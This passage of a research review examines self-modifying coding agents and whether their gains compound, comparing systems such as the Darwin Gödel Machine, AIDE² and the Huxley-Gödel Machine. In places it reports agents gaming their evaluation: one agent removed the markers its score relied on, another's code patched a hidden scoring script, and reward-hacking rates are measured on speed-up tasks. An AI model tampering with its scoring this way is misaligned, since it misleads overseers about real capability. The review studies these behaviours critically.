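The best agent solved 50% of its 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the starting agent. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51% of the same tasks. The second benchmark, Polyglot, consists of programming exercises in six languages. On its small test set, the score rose from 14% to 38%.

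Zhang and colleagues then ran both agents on the full Polyglot benchmark. The starting agent scored 14.2%, almost the same as before, but the best agent's score fell to 30.7%. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, because the best agent, unlike the starting agent, was selected for its score on the small set. The gain of 16.5 points on the full benchmark is the better estimate of the improvement.

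Three controls each changed one part of the search. The last column gives the share of new agents that could still edit code.

| Search | SWE-bench | Polyglot, small set | Working agents, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

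When the starting agent made every edit, the search still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so most of the improvement did not depend on self-modification. The other 11 points and the higher share of working agents are evidence that self-modification helped. The edited agents apparently made fewer mistakes when they changed their own code.

Zhang and colleagues describe the search in the last row as having no archive, and they use its poor result to argue for one. But that search also has no selection beyond requiring that the agent can still edit code. It continues from the newest working agent even if that agent's score has just collapsed, so it is not hill climbing. Comparing it with the full system therefore mostly measures the value of selection.

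The search that always edits the best agent is the fairer comparison because it is hill climbing on the score. It scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and about 8 points lower on Polyglot. The archive may explain the full system's lead, but Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Gupta and colleagues found no such advantage in a much larger comparison, though their programs solved mathematical problems and did not edit themselves.

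Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so strict hill climbing would have rejected them. This is another argument for the archive, but scores on 60 tasks are noisy, and one or both ancestors may only have seemed worse.

The budgets also differed. The full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the searches with a fixed editor and with only the latest agent cost about $10,000 each. All three runs produced the same number of new agents, but more of the full system's agents worked and went on to the 60-task test, which costs about $350. The controls could have run for more than twice as long on $22,000. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra time would not have helped much, because the search with a fixed editor improved early and then slowed.

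### What the agents changed, and where it helped

Most of the accepted changes were ordinary engineering. Some let agents view selected lines of a file and replace text without rewriting the whole file. Later versions made several attempts at a task and asked a language model to pick the best one.

One change made the agent check its work before submitting it. If it had edited nothing, or only test files, it restored the project and tried again, up to three attempts in all. This is sensible on SWE-bench, where editing only the tests can't fix a bug, but the same check would wrongly reject the agent's work if a user had asked it only to write tests.

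To find out how general the improvements were, Zhang and colleagues moved the best agents to other language models and benchmarks.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Language model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
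| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored nearly as high on Polyglot, a benchmark not used to evolve it, as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. This result is the strongest evidence that the search did more than fit its test set.

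The results for the agent evolved on Polyglot are less convincing. With two other models its advantage shrank to just over 1 point, and its 4.5-point gain on SWE-bench is about one standard error if the test used 200 tasks. Zhang and colleagues count all of these as successful transfers. A more likely explanation for the small gains is that many of the changes compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini, the model that solved the Polyglot tasks during the search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the self-editing in those runs, so the system being tested differed slightly from the one that wrote the edits.

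### What stayed fixed

The agents could rewrite their prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language model they relied on for most of their work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future system could also rewrite its own training script, which would cost far more. The rules for choosing parents and keeping agents were also fixed, and o1 proposed the changes throughout. A later system, HyperAgents, lets agents rewrite the routine that proposes changes.

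The evaluator was also fixed, although in the separate run on invented tool logs an agent removed the markers that the score relied on. A fixed evaluator limits how far selection can go. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), improvement slows or stops once an agent has learned everything its test can distinguish.

The design also assumes that an agent that solves coding tasks better will edit itself better. This is plausible because editing an agent is a coding task, but Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that one agent can solve coding tasks better than another without being better at editing itself.

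### Weco's AIDE²

Weco, a company that sells an automated research agent, announced a system called AIDE² on 14 July 2026. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) quotes the company as claiming "the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement". Weco published the details in September in a paper written entirely by its employees.

AIDE² improves a research agent, an agent that repeatedly edits a program to raise the program's score on some measure. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from a simplified version of AIDE, the company's earlier agent. In each step, an outer agent rewrote the current research agent's code. The new version then worked on tasks in machine learning, contest-style optimisation and agent design, with a fixed amount of money for each task. It replaced the current agent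 if its average score was higher.

To guard against overfitting, the search selected rewrites by their results on hidden data, while the research agent saw only a public score as it worked on a task. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so an ordinary search using that score would have accepted them.

In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites without human help and accepted seven. The hidden grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of the production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

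However, the production agent did the rewriting, and it stayed the same throughout. It also used a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.7, than the research agents, which used Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted version of the research agent became the next one to edit, but none edited anything in this run. In this respect the experiment resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's control with a fixed editor. It shows that an automated search can improve a research agent, but not that the improved agent is better at improving agents.

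Srikanth and colleagues tested that question separately, in what they call an "ignition test". They had the version accepted at step 47 drive three new searches of 50 steps each, while the production agent drove three others. All six searches started by editing the step-47 version. The final grades averaged 0.780 when the step-47 version drove the search and 0.782 when the production agent did. The step-47 version came close to its final grade in about half as many steps, but the runs varied so much that they call the result inconclusive.

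### Held-out results for AIDE²

Four benchmarks were not used for selection. Three cover the same broad kinds of work as the selection tasks, and in the fourth, an agent has to improve a physics-based weather model. The ranges are one standard error, and higher scores are better.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench, percentile | FML-Bench, % gain | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 1536 ± 33 | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.26 ± 0.21 |
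| Step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 73.0 ± 0.5 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Step 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 72.2 ± 1.1 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 70.8 ± 0.7 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.40 ± 0.19 |

The final version clearly improved on the starting version, so the gains extended beyond the tasks used for selection. Its results against the production agent are more mixed. It leads by a wide margin on ALE-Bench, but the production agent did no better there than the simplified agent the search started from. The two agents are level on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is about one standard error. The impressive-looking weather result comes from three runs on one task.

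After step 47, the search accepted two more rewrites. They helped on ALE-Bench and made no clear difference elsewhere, even though the hidden grade had risen each time.

The most useful change was probably to the agent's memory. The final version replaced the full history of attempts, which the starting version had put into most prompts, with a short summary. By the end of a run, this made a typical prompt about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks, which left more money for further attempts. The final version also switched among five styles of solution, and every five steps it tried a new style on its best program.

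The agent had also picked up some bloat. One accepted rule was meant to stop it from submitting a program with a lucky score, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs, they found that the rule had never changed which program the agent chose. They say it is unclear which parts of the final agent matter.

Another accepted change affected the evaluator. One task's hidden scoring script crashed if a single test case failed, and the final agent's code included a patch that prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair, since the agent could have exploited the fault instead. But repairing the scoring script can raise an agent's grade without making the agent better at research, and the patch shows that the agent's code could affect how the hidden tests ran. The held-out benchmarks are therefore better evidence of improvement than the higher grade.

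Srikanth and colleagues also measured how often the agents resorted to "reward hacking" when asked to speed up small graphics-chip programs. A result counted as reward hacking if most of the speed-up disappeared, or the program crashed, inside a real training run. The rate fell from 55% for the starting version to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the production agent. There were only 38 cases, so the final version's lead over the production agent amounts to about three cases. One possible cause of the fall is an instruction in the final version's code that reminds the language model to expect hidden tests.

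All of these tasks give the agent a number to improve, but much research has no such number. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues that MINT Research describes, other agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers rated the results 2 and 1 out of 6.

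### The company's interest

Weco benefits commercially if people believe the result. Its product documentation lists improving the code around language models as a common use of its software, and AI Engineer reports that the company raised $8 million in 2025. Weco also chose the selection tasks, the held-out benchmarks and the agents to compare. But it reported the inconclusive ignition test and the rule that did nothing. Its main baseline was also its own product, which it had no obvious reason to weaken.

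Xu and colleagues point out that the budget in these comparisons excludes the eight-day search. It also excludes the two years of work on the production agent, so the omissions do not clearly favour either agent. Excluding the search matters more when comparing the final agent with a simple method such as independent refinement, which needs no such search.

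## Measurements of whether self-improvement compounds

The best score in a search by self-modifying agents can rise for two reasons. The agents may get better at improving themselves, so that later edits are better than earlier ones. Or edits may help about as often as they hurt throughout, and the search keeps the ones that helped. The gains are real in both cases, but they compound only in the first.

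Selection alone can raise an agent's score substantially, even if the agent gets no better at editing. Suppose the true effects of edits average zero, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and that children inherit their parents' ability. The best of ten edits then gains 1.54 × 6.4 = 9.9 points on average, so three rounds of keeping the best of ten would raise an agent from 20% to about 50%. The calculation assumes that tests are perfect and that the spread of edit effects doesn't shrink as scores rise, so a real search would need more attempts.

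### Whether an edit fixes the failure that prompted it

For most edits, the Darwin Gödel Machine bases its proposal on a randomly chosen task that the parent agent failed. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) used the system's public logs to test whether the choice of task affected what the edit fixed.

If aiming an edit at a chosen task had no effect, the edit would fix that task no more often than the parent's other failures. Suppose a parent failed 20 tasks and its child solves three of them. By luck alone, the chosen task has a 3 in 20 chance of being one of the three. The sum of these chances over all edits is the number of chosen tasks the children would be expected to solve by luck. This method doesn't require an estimate of how hard the tasks are, and it remains valid when earlier results influence which agents become parents.

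The logs cover six runs, including controls, and contain 145 edits that the test could use. The children solved 12 of the chosen tasks (8.3%), against 16.4 expected by chance. They solved 11.6% of the parents' other failures, and the difference between the two rates is small enough to be due to chance. If seeing a failure had raised its repair rate by 8 percentage points, a test of this kind would have detected the effect 89% of the time. There was also no sign that edits favoured the chosen task's programming language or code repository.

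The feedback may still have been useful, because the system requests general improvements. Early in the main SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. This test would not detect an edit that helps with all failures equally. The result counts against the narrower idea that the agents improved by diagnosing and repairing particular failures.

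### Edits that average close to zero

He also measured how much each edit changed the SWE-bench score, using tasks that both parent and child had attempted. The last two columns compare the best score in each run with simulations in which the average edit has no effect.

| Search | Mean change per edit | Standard deviation | Best score | Simulated best score, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
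| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | +1.1 points | 7.2 | 50% | 51% (37–65%) |
| Starting agent makes every edit | −0.7 points | 6.9 | 39% | 44% (31–59%) |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | +0.1 points | 3.3 | 23% | 24% (23–27%) |

The first average comes from 39 edits. Its standard error is about 1.2 points, so the true average could easily be zero. A typical edit in the full system fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. Edits aimed at goals the developers wrote in advance, such as avoiding empty answers, did no better on average than edits based on a failed task.

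Each simulation used the real system's rules for choosing parents, with the noise, the spread of edit effects and the share of working agents all estimated from the logs. Selection among edits whose effects averaged zero was enough to reproduce all three results. He stresses that such a process could have produced the scores, but that the simulations don't show it did. The inputs came from the same runs the simulations had to match, and the ranges are wide enough that edits with a small positive average effect would probably fit too.

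Children's scores followed their parents' scores with a slope of 0.65, so selection had plenty of inherited variation to act on. The breeder's equation requires such variation for progress.

If self-improvement compounds, better agents should also make better edits. In the full system, the gain per edit did not rise with the parent's score, and it fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. However, an agent that solves more tasks has fewer failures left to fix and more successes to break, so the average gain could fall even if its editing had improved.

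### More working offspring

In the original controls, agents produced working offspring more often when they edited themselves than when the starting agent made every edit. By He's count, the rates on SWE-bench were 49% with self-editing and 33% with the starting agent as editor. The self-editing rate rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second, while the starting agent's rate fell from 42% to 23%. On Polyglot, the overall rates were 75% with self-editing and 23% with the starting agent.

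The fixed editor was apparently less successful at modifying agents that had become less like it. Self-editing agents avoided this problem and gave selection more candidates. In the simulations, the two searches differed mainly in how often they produced working offspring, and their median best scores were 7 points apart. More working offspring could therefore account for much of the 11-point gap between the real searches, even if the average edit was no better.

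This is a form of self-improvement, but it has a limit. An agent that starts with 43% of its offspring working can at most raise that to 100%, which multiplies the number of working candidates by about 2.3.

### When feedback helps

He then ran two controlled studies with small language models. In the first, Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions by following written instructions, and rewrote the instructions after seeing one question it had failed and the correct answer. These targeted edits fixed the question it had seen 52% of the time and the other failed questions 27% of the time.

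But the average score fell by 19 points, because the new instructions broke many answers that had been correct. More than half of these answers failed because of their form, for example by running out of space or using the wrong format. The model had often rewritten the line that controlled both.

Edits raised the score by an average of 5.4 points when He had planted wrong rules in the instructions, such as one to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, because correcting one rule could fix many failures. But the model didn't always recognise a bad rule. Another rule said to write counts in words, so the agent answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". In six of 12 such cases, the model concluded that the agent had failed to follow the rule, and none of the 12 edits solved the problem.

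The second study followed a plan written before the data existed. It used 240 held-out questions and prevented the editor from changing the answer format. Showing Qwen3-4B the target question, instead of a similar failure, made it 20 percentage points more likely to fix that question. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

Fixing the target rarely raised the held-out score unless many failures had the same cause. Over eight rounds of editing and selection, Qwen3-4B gained 13 to 15 points on held-out questions when its instructions contained a planted rule, and almost nothing otherwise. A program-writing agent with a fault that had not been planted, repeatedly comparing dollars with cents, gained about 10 points when the editor was directed to the relevant part of its code.

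He did not vary shared causes independently of other differences, such as the starting score, so the pattern is only suggestive. It fits the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose early edits repaired crude tools that affected many tasks. If gains depend on fixing such faults, the gains should shrink as fewer faults remain, unless the agents also get better at finding less obvious ones.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

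Compounding requires some agents to produce better descendants than others. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper, Wang and colleagues measured how well an agent's own score predicts the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 in a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 in a run of SICA. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.27, respectively. A search that prefers high scorers may therefore neglect agents whose descendants would do better.

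Some of this mismatch is probably noise. Scores from a few dozen tasks are imprecise, which lowers any correlation, and an agent with many descendants has more chances that one of them will score high.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine replaces the agent's score with the pass rate of its *clade*, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. This can reverse a ranking, as the following example shows.

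| | Agent's own tests | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Agent B | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 32 of 60 (53%) |

The search chooses the next parent by *Thompson sampling*, which turns the uncertainty about each pass rate into a random draw:

```
for each agent in the archive:
    draw a number from Beta(t × (1 + clade passes),
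                            t × (1 + clade failures))
edit the agent with the highest number
```

The Beta distribution covers the pass rates that are plausible given the results so far. With t = 1, the number drawn for B is higher than the number drawn for A about 97% of the time. If the search used only the agents' own tests, A's number would be higher about 90% of the time. When an agent's clade has no results, any number between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so new agents can still be selected. The value of t rises as the budget runs out, which concentrates the draws around the measured pass rates.

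The search also runs tests one task at a time, and it chooses which agent to test with the same sampling method, based on each agent's own results. It limits the number of agents to about N^0.6 after N tests, or 55 agents after 800 tests.

Wang and colleagues prove a theorem that connects this method to the original Gödel machine. Define a clade's true value as the expected performance of the best agent it will contain when the search ends. A search that always knew this value could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

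- Only the performance of the final agent counts.
- Tests are repeatable, and the machine knows exactly how they measure performance.
- Proofs cost nothing.
- Every self-modification costs one unit of a known budget.

In the proof, this version of the Gödel machine keeps either the current agent or its newest child at each step and permanently discards the other. The final agent must come from the clade of the agent it keeps, so that clade's true value is the expected result of keeping that agent. The machine therefore only has to keep the agent whose clade has the higher true value.

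The theorem does not establish that past pass rates estimate the true value well. A clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones has a high value but a low pass rate. The search reduces this problem by testing better agents more often. The clade pass rate did predict the best descendant better than an agent's own score, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid circularity, the calculation left out the agent itself and the branch containing the best descendant.

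This does not show that some agents were better editors. Descendants inherit their ancestors' ability to solve tasks, so a clade of good problem solvers will tend to produce more good problem solvers even if every agent edits equally well.

| After 800 tests | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
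| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks on each benchmark, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs. The difference in computing time is larger. On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, though part of the saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel. SICA ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 tests.

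A longer run used 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the final agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people.

### Hyperagents

A *hyperagent* combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with a meta agent whose only instruction was to modify any part of the code.

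Each search ran five times on two tasks together: predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. The median accuracy on held-out papers rose from 0% to 71%, but it stayed at 0% when the original meta agent made every edit.

They then tested whether the evolved meta agents could improve programs for the new task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 attempts and could not change during the test. Its score was the improvement in grading accuracy from the starting task agent to the best one it produced. They also transferred each half of the hyperagent separately to find out which half mattered.

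| Transferred from the earlier runs | Improvement in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

All five runs in which only the meta agent was evolved beat all five runs with the original meta agent. If the two kinds of meta agent were equally good, this would happen by chance once in 252 times. This is the clearest evidence so far that a search can improve the procedure that writes the variants. Both groups used the same selection method and started with the same task agent, so selection among task agents does not explain the difference. The evolved meta agents had acquired general techniques, such as tracking scores across generations and keeping notes on what had worked.

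The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because its language model could not grade. Much of the improvement may therefore come from fixing the format, which the original meta agent rarely managed in 50 attempts. The evolved meta agents could also make more language model calls per attempt, since the budget limited attempts rather than computation.

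A longer test gives less support for compounding. After 200 attempts in which the meta agents could keep changing, searches that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 and those that began with the original reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier experience gave the search a head start but had little or no effect on its final score. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, and that progress levelled off within a few hundred attempts.

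The tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in these experiments. In a separate trial, the agents could rewrite the parent-selection rule, starting from random choice. The average test score was 0.49 with their rules, 0.43 with random choice and 0.53 with the rule people designed. None of these differences was statistically significant.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search but gave the editor more evidence. An agent may see its own attempts at two tasks, which helps to separate a recurring weakness from an accident. It may instead see how an agent from another lineage handled a task that it failed itself. It then tries to work out what the other agent did better and add that to its own code, without copying the other agent's code.

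Comparing failures across tasks could help an editor find the fault in an agent's code. Suppose a task needs six features of the code to be right, and one is wrong. An editor that sees only this failure has a 1 in 6 chance of guessing which. If a second task fails for the same reason and depends on only two of those six features, the chance rises to 1 in 2. Liu and colleagues prove that comparison helps in a model like this, but they assume that the editor can use the evidence correctly.

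The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine were compared using the same starting agents, with 200 tests and 24 edits each. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. The gap was much wider on Polyglot, where the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 93.2%. The agent that the Mendel Gödel Machine evolved on Polyglot also did better on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, scoring 26.7% compared with 13.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent and 16.7% for the starting agent.

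Removing the comparison between lineages lowered the Polyglot score to 74.6%, below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%. The reduced version still had one kind of comparison that the Huxley-Gödel Machine lacks, so either the two kinds only work well together or results vary a lot between runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of runs.

If the Polyglot result holds up, it shows that better evidence produces better edits, which fits the controlled finding that edits help most when they repair a shared cause. But people designed the comparisons, and the experiment did not test whether later agents used them better than earlier ones, so the result is not evidence about whether self-improvement compounds.

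### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to have agents from different points in a run each edit the same set of programs many times, with the same amount of computation. The researcher would score every edit on held-out tasks, including edits that a search would discard. Later agents should produce more working programs or larger gains if agents become better editors, but the same results as early agents if the improvement comes only from selection.

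Such a test needs about 160 edits from each of two agents to detect a 2-point difference in the average effect of their edits, given a standard deviation of 7.2 points and the same error rates as in the earlier calculations. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of about $350 for a 60-task test, testing all 320 edits would cost $112,000, five times the cost of the original run.

The researcher should also compare the best result from a fixed number of attempts, as Zhang and colleagues did, because the average can favour an editor that changes nothing.

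Ordinary searches could provide some of the evidence with little extra work. He recommends choosing at random which failure to show the editor and recording three things for each edit: whether it fixed that failure, how many of the parent's other failures it fixed, and how many correct answers it broke. Developers should also report results before the search discards the worst candidates, because stricter filtering can otherwise be mistaken for better editing.

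*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes another approach, in which agents inspect earlier modifications and combine compatible ones without using task scores to decide what to keep. If agents improved steadily under this rule, selection on scores could not be the cause. But the agents would still be choosing among edits, so the result would measure their judgment as well as their ability to write edits.

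Recursion also requires the search to use its improved procedure to make later agents, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a control for this step. An improved editor revises itself in two runs with the same budget, one using what it has learned and one with that knowledge withheld. The run that uses the knowledge should produce the better editor, and that editor should also outperform the editor that made it.

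Even a success in that test would show only one round of compounding. Srikanth and colleagues required several improvements within a run before calling its progress a trend, because a single good rewrite can be luck. However, their test of AIDE² as an editor compared only two versions. A test of compounding would need to compare editors from more stages of a run, perhaps five, on the same job. If the editors' results rose from stage to stage and then levelled off, the agents would have become better editors up to a limit.
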